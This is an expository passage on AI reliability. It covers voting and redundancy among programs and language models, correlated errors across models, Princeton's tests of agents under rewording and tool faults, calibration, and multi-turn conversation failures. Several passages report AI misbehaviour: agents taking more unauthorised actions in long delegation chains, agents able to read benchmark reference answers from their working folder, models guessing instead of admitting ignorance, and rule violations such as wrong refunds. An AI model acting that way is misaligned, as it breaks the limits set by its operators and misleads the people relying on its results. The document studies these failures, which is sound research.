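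Shared causes of failure quickly reduce this benefit. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) use a standard calculation that splits each component's failures into a shared part and an independent part. If half of each sensor's failures are shared, a common cause makes all three fail 5% of the time. Otherwise, each sensor has a 5.3% chance of failing independently, and there is a 0.8% chance that two or more fail together. Overall, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all the failures are shared, three sensors are no better than one.

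The part that counts the votes can also fail, with probability v. If Φ is the chance that at least two components fail, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)Φ. Extra components can reduce Φ but not v.

### Programs written separately

To guard against common-cause failures, separate teams can write programs to the same specification, and the programs can then vote as the sensors do. Voting works as well as the simple calculation suggests only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Each student wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random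 tests.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests and checked the results against a trusted reference program. Twenty-three programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

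The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one overlooked a way that three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the one by the programmer with the most experience of such systems. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that, for this problem, assuming that the programs failed independently would overstate the reliability of a vote.

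In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The main mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

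Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs could outvote it. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Any group with at least two of those programs also failed all 419, because voting could not correct a mistake that most of the group shared.

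### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, a team mainly from the IT company Cognizant, used voting on a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving only one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests that the team cites, leading models could write out a full solution for five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

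Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a model for every move. Each call included the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model had to return its move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. The model therefore never had to plan or read a long transcript.

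The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each step, the software collected answers until one of them had three more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p and the required lead is k votes, then

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This formula makes the pessimistic assumption that all wrong answers are the same. With a typical error rate of one in 1,000, it gives these results:

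| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a mistake about 1,000 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total cost of s steps is proportional to s ln s. For a 95% chance of a run with no errors, a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of four votes instead of three and would cost about 1,300 times as much.

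This calculation depends on the steps being small. Two answers that each contain thousands of moves will rarely match, because each is likely to contain a mistake. Under the team's assumptions, a call covering 1,000 moves would need about 2.7 attempts for each usable vote, and one covering 10,000 moves would need about 22,000.

The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested a new one. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. In one of them, the model treated a disk as free to move although the smallest disk lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves when, according to its instructions, there should have been only one, and it kept trying to resolve the contradiction until it reached the length limit. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur at the same steps. When the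 team repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong at far more steps than would be expected if the errors were independent.

The run finished with every move correct. Three votes were enough for most steps, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the sample answers from that step, the model confused the top and bottom of a pile and tried to move disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top. Two of these answers made the same wrong move but recorded different positions afterwards, so they counted as separate candidates and the votes for that move were split.

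Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle without any of this. They wanted to test whether a model could carry out a known plan for a million steps, and it did. The result is weaker evidence about tasks where someone has to find the plan first. In a preliminary experiment, the team had models divide up multiplication problems themselves and vote on the divisions. With enough votes, this system solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

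### Slips and misconceptions

Voting worked on the puzzle because the model was more likely to be right than wrong at every step. If it had been right only 40% of the time at some step, and had given the same wrong answer the rest of the time, extra votes would have made the wrong result almost certain. The right move would have won 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time with a required lead of ten.

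*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general form of this result for questions with two possible answers. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of questions on which each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. The two models from the discussion of DeepMind's exam are each right 97% of the time. A majority vote of three samples raises the erratic model's accuracy to 99.7%, but the model with blind spots stays at 97% with any number of votes, because sampling again does not change what the model has learned.

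Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. This test could not rule out about 300 such steps among the full million, and a wrong answer winning the vote on even one of them would have ruined the solution. The complete run was therefore much stronger evidence.

The same distinction applies to numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of quantities. One model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around that model's average, so taking the mean removed the variation but left the bias. Using different models didn't solve the problem, because their errors had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula used earlier for responses in the same conversation, 30 estimates with that correlation are equivalent to only about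 1.65 independent ones.

Telling one model to think in different ways is not enough either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an effort to make votes on competition mathematics more independent by assigning a different strategy to each attempt, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. This did not work as intended, and the ability of the underlying model mattered more.

### How often different models fail together

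Different companies train their models separately, so we might expect their models to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both had answered wrongly. Counting all agreement would have been misleading, since two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

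When two models on the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A tempting wrong option would raise these figures even without shared training, but the shared errors would still make majority voting less reliable.

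These figures show how wrong answers agree. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models are wrong together. If every model in a group is wrong on the same questions, and those questions make up a share β of the total, neither a vote among the models nor a router (a program that chooses which model's answer to use) can be right more than 1 − β of the time. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The measured rate rests on just 17 problems, with a confidence interval of 3% to 8%, but the gap shows that pairwise correlations can't be relied on to reveal how often a whole group fails.

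Even when at least one model gives the right answer, picking it out from the wrong ones is hard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a set of Colombian law questions. At least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority answer was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so weaker models often outvoted the best one.

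Copies of the same model give even less protection. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on tasks that a conventional program could score. When both agents used the same Mistral model, one failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other failed 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%.

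In that test, one agent handed its work to the other, so the first agent's mistakes may have caused some of the second's. But copies that worked separately also failed together on more than 80% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. As with METR's tasks, differences in difficulty would produce some overlap even between independent runs. For example, if each agent failed 75% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, each would fail 37.5% of the time overall and both would fail together 28% of the time. The measured rate of joint failure was higher, at 36.3%, so the two copies nearly always got the same result.

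Replacing the second agent's model with one from another company reduced the overlap from 90% to 79%. When the two models were different, whether they also came from different companies had no consistent effect. A buyer who chooses two suppliers for independence should therefore measure how often their models fail together.

### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

At step 10,241 of the puzzle, a few lines of ordinary code could have rejected the wrong move, because the rules do not allow disk 13 to go on top of disk 2. The check would have worked even if all 18 votes had been wrong, because it would not have depended on the model's reading of the position. Another vote from the same model can repeat the mistake in that reading.

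The billing assistant from earlier can fail in the same way. If three copies read an outdated policy page, all three will quote the old late fee, and their agreement may make the answer look more trustworthy. Comparing the fee with the company's current price list would reveal the error. Suppose outdated pages make 5% of answers wrong. Voting among three copies leaves that rate at 5%, while a check that catches four-fifths of these errors reduces the rate of undetected errors to 1%. The company still needs to handle the rejected answers, for example by correcting the page or passing the customer to a member of staff.

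A second language model works as this kind of checker only if its errors differ from those of the first. Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade the others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. When a judge and the model it was grading made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. Adding more judges does not necessarily help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

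Comparing two answers can also be useful without a vote, if there is a safe action to take when they differ. Knight and Leveson mention that the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two different programs and disconnected if the results stayed too far apart, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither system needed to identify which program was right, though either would have missed a mistake common to its two programs.

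### When redundancy is worth its cost

The evidence supports using voting on tasks that people can divide into short steps, where correct answers can be matched automatically and mistakes vary from one sample to the next. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has all of these properties, but few office tasks do. A vote that requires exact matches would be split between two equally good programs if their code differed, and the most common draft of a letter is not necessarily the best.

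Separate steps also need a reliable way to pass on information. Pan and colleagues warn that an agent given no new evidence merely reprocesses what earlier agents knew and may lose details. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found that in some hierarchies of agents, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions even when the agents completed more of their tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend checking each important action against the original authorisation, because a summary passed between agents may omit a restriction.

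Where voting is possible, it may still be no more accurate than the best model used alone. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read the official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5 mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made seven in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. Their majority vote was wrong once. The vote would not have helped someone who knew that GPT-5 mini was the best, but it would have avoided nearly all the errors for someone who might otherwise have chosen the Qwen model. The test covered too few chemicals to show whether the vote is really less accurate than GPT-5 mini. The researchers also calculated that if the software combining the answers failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

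## Princeton's tests of agents under rewording and tool faults

Most of the tests described so far gave models clearly written requests and working tools. In everyday use, customers make typing errors, databases time out and suppliers rename the fields in their data. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University measured how much such disturbances lower agents' success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In late November 2026, the team's results website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still listed the same 15 models and had no results for the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models tested on DeepMind's exam.

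The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions with short answers, which may require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The other set is 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench. The remaining 24 were left out because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 53% of the time on all 50 tasks and 72% of the time on the 26 sound ones, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. Some of its apparent failures on the full set were therefore probably due to faults in the oracle.

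The plan was to run each task five times under normal conditions and then repeat it under three kinds of disturbance. For rewording, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and phrases such as "latest census pls". For tool faults, the test software gave every tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. The third disturbance was a change in data formats, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM and a field called flight_number became flightNumber.

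### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a given task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three (p = 0.6) score only 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure tracks repeatability, not correctness. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2 over five runs, since four or five of the tosses sometimes match by chance.

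An earlier version of the paper used a formula that mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the team corrected it.

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, answered 12.9% of the GAIA questions correctly, with an outcome consistency of 0.84. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly, but its consistency was only 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues report that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula also contributes to this pattern, since a model with an average accuracy of 12.9% fails most tasks nearly every time and so can't score below 0.55, whereas the minimum at 62.8% is 0.07.

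On τ-bench, the differences between models are often tiny. The tracker's accuracies for individual models are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. With three runs, a task scores 1 for outcome consistency if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't. Princeton University's *taubench airline* pages list an overall outcome consistency of 0.829 for GPT-5.5 and 0.795 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5's runs therefore agreed on 21 tasks and GPT-5.2's on 20.

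The team also measured whether an agent takes the same steps each time. Agents tend to choose a similar mix of actions but perform them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in the mix and 0.53 for consistency in the order. As with wording, a change of order is a failure only if the service has to keep the order the same, but it still lowers the agent's overall reliability score. Variation in cost and running time also lowers that score.

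### Tool faults, changed formats and rewording

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If rewording lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, its score is 0.75. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how accurate the agent normally is. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a robustness score of 0.98 on τ-bench, where the model succeeded in 20.5% of its normal runs.

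These are the results on GAIA for seven of the models, from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page:

| Model | Accuracy | Tool faults | Changed formats | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
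| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Fourteen of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, while GPT-5.2 fell from about 33% accuracy to 21%. Rewording the questions generally did more damage. Models then kept 82% of their normal accuracy on average, with a range of 66% to 100%. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle tool failures better than rewording.

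The fault test was much milder than its 20% rate suggests. According to the published outline of the code, the software that injects the faults also retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive tries. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter at least one fault in 19% of tasks, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it.

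Most of these faults were also easy to notice. Timeouts, server errors, refused connections and messages about too many requests made up 90% of them. The other 10%, about one call in 500, returned incomplete, malformed or empty data. An empty list of flights looks the same whether there are no flights or the database has failed, and an agent that can't tell the difference may confidently give a customer the wrong answer. The scores show that agents handle obvious faults, but they are weak evidence of how agents handle bad data.

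Rewording mattered less on τ-bench for some of the newer models. GPT-5.5 lost nothing and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost 16%. The team suggests that the airline's tools leave few ways to act on a request, so a slight misreading does limited harm. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a different web search, and every later step builds on that search.

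Some of the measured sensitivity may come from the rewordings themselves. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the information, but the paper describes no check that it did so, only a filter that removed versions shorter than ten characters. One published example, from a stronger setting than the main tests used, changes a traveller's three checked bags to "a few bags with me", three in total. That wording could leave an airline employee unsure whether the bags are checked or hand luggage.

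### Why sentences have no operating envelope

A pump maker can describe a pump's robustness as an envelope of operating conditions, such as grit up to 5 millimetres across and a mains voltage no lower than 200 volts. These limits have units, and the conditions within them can be ordered by severity. A pump that can pass 5-millimetre grit will almost certainly pass 3-millimetre grit, so engineers can test near the limits and infer a good deal about the range between them. Aviation standards similarly include tests at extremes of temperature and vibration.

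Wording has no comparable scale. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share only one word but are the same request. "Refund the order if it has not shipped" and "refund the order if it has now shipped" differ by one letter but are opposite requests. Zhao warns that closeness doesn't prove that two inputs make the same demand, even when it is measured as the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text.

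The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of prompts for LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that handles the most extreme rewording will also handle milder ones.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) removes part of the difficulty by judging what an agent did rather than how its text reads. It treats two runs as equivalent if they leave the system in the same end state, such as the same meeting in the same calendar, though someone still has to decide whether the original and altered requests were for the same meeting. The benchmark also tests repeated attempts, altered requests and tool faults in combination, which is sensible because these conditions can occur together.

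### Weighting rewordings by how often people use them

Zhao's proposal, local probabilistic robustness, starts from the people who use the service. For a demand d, such as asking why a bill includes a late fee, K(x | d) is the probability that a customer expresses it in the form x. If q(x) is the chance that the assistant fails on that form, then

local probabilistic robustness = Σₓ K(x | d) · (1 − q(x))

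This is the chance that the assistant meets the requirement, averaged over the ways in which customers actually put the question. Suppose the billing assistant from earlier has these failure rates for questions about late fees:

| Form of the question | Share of customers | Chance of serious failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Abbreviations and typing errors | 15% | 4% | 0.6% |
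| Mixture of two languages | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |

The failure probability is 2%, and the local probabilistic robustness is 98%. A tester who tried only the full sentence would report a failure rate of 0.5%, and one who gave all three forms equal weight would report 8.2%. The result would change with the customers, as with the mix of disputes.

Princeton's rewording scores give equal weight to five model-generated versions, so they show that an agent is sensitive to wording but not how often that sensitivity would cause problems for its users. Zhao suggests estimating the weights by looking at how customers rephrase their requests, or by asking people to express the same need in their own words.

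A company that tests with a random sample of real conversations doesn't need this separate calculation, because the sample already contains customers' wordings in the right proportions. Adding it would count the same variation twice, which Zhao cautions against. The calculation is useful when the company has records of what customers want but tests with requests its own staff wrote.

### Disturbances that somebody chooses

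Estimating a failure probability requires assuming that how often each input occurs doesn't depend on whether the system can handle it. That is true of silt entering a pump's pit, but not of an attacker, who looks for inputs the system can't handle and uses them.

Suppose that one request in a million causes the billing assistant to disclose another customer's account. With 1,000 ordinary disputes a day, this would happen about once in three years. An attacker who finds wording that triggers the failure can cause it every time, and may share the wording with others. The one-in-a-million figure is still correct for ordinary customers, but it doesn't measure how hard that wording is to find.

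A long record without failures is weak evidence that a system can resist attack, since it may only mean that nobody has looked for a weakness. If the company blocks one wording, the attacker can search for another, whereas floods don't change in response to a better pump. Security testers can still take useful measurements, such as how many hours a skilled team needed to break in, but the results depend on the team's methods and knowledge of the system. Probably partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their study and test only natural variation and accidental faults.

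### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

After each task, the Princeton team asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100, then scored these ratings on calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares stated confidence with the success rate. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and succeeds half the time, the gap is 40 points and its calibration is 0.60. Discrimination is the chance that a task the agent completed received a higher rating than one it failed, so an agent that rated its work at random would score about 0.5.

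| Model | Calibration, GAIA | Calibration, τ-bench | Discrimination, GAIA | Discrimination, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

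Each newer model was better calibrated than its predecessor. Some of that improvement may have come from higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge, because older agents were usually overconfident. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its calibration rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though its ratings are as uninformative as before.

A company that wants to pass doubtful cases to staff needs an agent with good discrimination, and newer models have not consistently improved on it. GPT-5.5 scored much higher than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench but slightly lower on GAIA. Both newer Gemini models scored lower than their predecessors on both benchmarks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was barely better than chance on τ-bench. That last result is uncertain because the model failed only 15 of its 78 normal runs there.

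The team combines calibration and discrimination in the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reported its average accuracy, a, after every task would score 1 − a(1 − a). For Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA, that would be 0.84. It scored 0.80, so its users would have learned more from one fixed number than from its individual ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for a fixed number.

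An agent that recognises a likely mistake can also decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, the firm counts how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, published in November 2026, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

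If two models each know half the answers, one that guesses on 59% of the rest will get about 30% of all questions wrong, while one that guesses on 4% will get 2% wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best scores on DeepMind's exam, so a model can be very accurate on easy questions and still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Developers can also reduce guessing without making a model more knowledgeable. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 had gained 12 points over Opus 4.6 on the test's overall index, mainly by giving fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones.

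### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. They calculate overall reliability as the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. On GAIA, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2% between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, while reliability rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.2% and reliability from 0.78 to 0.82. On τ-bench, the reliability gain was larger than on GAIA for the Flash models, from 0.72 to 0.86, and similar for the Pro models, from 0.81 to 0.86.

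Princeton University also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 scores 0.79, well above the 0.72 of GPT-5.2 in its standard setting, so the comparison is presumably with the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons for longer.

The accuracy and reliability scales are not directly comparable. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded at only 17% of tasks, averaged over both benchmarks, but its reliability was already 0.69, which left later models little room to improve it. A fairer comparison is the share of the remaining shortfall that each new model removed. On GAIA, the newer Flash model removed 61% of its predecessor's errors and 38% of its shortfall in reliability. The newer Pro model removed 50% and 18%. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than it looks on a chart of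 the raw scores.

The overall score leaves out safety, which the team reports separately because an average could hide rare but serious harm. GPT-4o reviewed each τ-bench conversation for rule violations, such as skipping an identity check. It found violations in 5 of GPT-5.5's 78 runs and 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models.

### Will capable models simply become reliable?

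Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents still need separate reliability tests as accuracy rises, because current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. They accept that a model that always succeeds would not need such tests, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time.

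The formula for outcome consistency supports their reply, because high accuracy guarantees high consistency only when accuracy is close to 100%. At an average accuracy of 80%, consistency can be as low as 0.36, while at 98% it can't be lower than 0.92. Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in other ways. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 63, but GPT-5.5 handled rewording better and was much better at telling its successes from its failures.

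Still, the objection is partly right. Sensitivity to rewording on GAIA fell with each new model in the table's three product lines, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on DeepMind's exam show that a strong model can be almost perfectly consistent on easy questions. Discrimination is the better argument for separate tests because it got worse in several models as their accuracy rose. How much this matters depends on the use. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work with an agent that is right 90% of the time, but an airline that lets the same agent issue refunds unsupervised has nobody to catch its mistakes.

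The team acknowledges that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. With 26 airline tasks, a 0.05 difference in robustness between two models that are normally right 80% of the time amounts to about one task. The team also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions) for each benchmark. Another scaffold might retry failed calls more times, or ask the customer to confirm an ambiguous request, and the same model would look more robust.

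The scaffold can distort the results in less obvious ways. While preparing the final version of the study, the team found that agents could get GAIA's reference answers from a file in their working folder or from copies on the web, and it blocked these routes. It also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. An agent that fails the same tasks every time gets full marks for outcome consistency, so the defect had raised the agents' scores on that measure.

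## Whether a model recovers from a wrong turn in a conversation

A robustness test counts how often a disturbance makes an agent fail, while resilience concerns what happens after the failure. Conversations are convenient for studying resilience because each new message from the user can reveal that the model has misunderstood something. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models all of a task's requirements at once with revealing them one message at a time. Revealing them gradually lowered scores by an average of 39% across 15 models.

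### Splitting an instruction into pieces

The team, from Microsoft and Salesforce, took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. In one, the model must work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his sister, the hourly rate, the target of 60 and finally the melting in later messages. A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours, and must then change its answer to five.

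The six kinds of task were writing short programs, querying databases, calling other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in every format, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

As a control, the team put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95% of their original score with the list, but only 61% when the pieces came one at a time. The team had already dropped instructions for which the list worked much worse than the original, so the 95% partly reflects that selection. It still shows that splitting the remaining instructions lost little information. Some scores fell much more than average, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for calling other software dropping from 97.8% to 36.3%.

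The scoring favoured the split conversations because a model could answer after every message and received the score of its best answer (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version).

Spreading a task over several messages does not always make a model perform worse. When the team gave GPT-4o a German document to translate two sentences at a time, it did no worse than when it received the whole document at once. New sentences leave the translation of earlier ones largely unchanged, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

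The 39% is not a failure rate for everyday use, which would depend on how often people leave out requirements and add them later. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which people reproducing complete instructions through a chat window revealed everything in only 34% of cases. Few people would split a request into as many pieces as the simulated user did, but in a smaller test with 31 complex instructions, splitting each into just two pieces caused a large loss.

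### Lower ability or more variation

To find out whether models had become less able or more erratic, the team looked at the ten scores for each instruction. It called the 90th percentile, which reflects a model's best runs, "aptitude", and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71, while its 10th fell from 70 to 20.

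These measures exaggerate the contrast when a task has only right and wrong answers. With the usual percentile formula, two right answers out of ten are enough for an aptitude of 100. A model that went from nine right answers to two would keep an aptitude of 100, but its unreliability would rise from 10 to 100. Most people would say such a model had become much worse at the task.

Most of the extra failures came from inconsistent behaviour rather than inability. For most instructions that a model could handle in a single message, it still succeeded in some of the split conversations. Recovery is therefore plausible, since another attempt has a fair chance of success.

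Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 for complete instructions, but it was still 29.7 for split instructions, even when the simulated user was also at temperature zero. Small numerical differences can still change an early reply, which then affects the rest of the conversation.

### How an early guess stays in the conversation

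In one published conversation, the user asks Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries before saying what Andrew baked. The model makes up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant with 250 calories and a raspberry mille-feuille with 320.

The user then mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its list as a fifth type and guesses 85 calories each. The user next mentions 300 mini blueberry muffins, and the model adds them as a sixth type at 120 calories each. When the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, the model applies this to the croissant and the other pastries it invented.

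The last two messages give the calories in a normal cinnamon roll (600) and a normal blueberry muffin (450). The model correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and then 45,000 for the muffins, but never adds the two, so its final answer is 45,000 instead of 85,000. By then it has corrected its calorie guesses and stopped mentioning the croissant, but it is still calculating each type of pastry separately instead of answering the original question.

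A guess can have this effect because the software sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn. If u stands for the user's messages and a for the model's answers, the third answer comes from the probability distribution

P(a₃ | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

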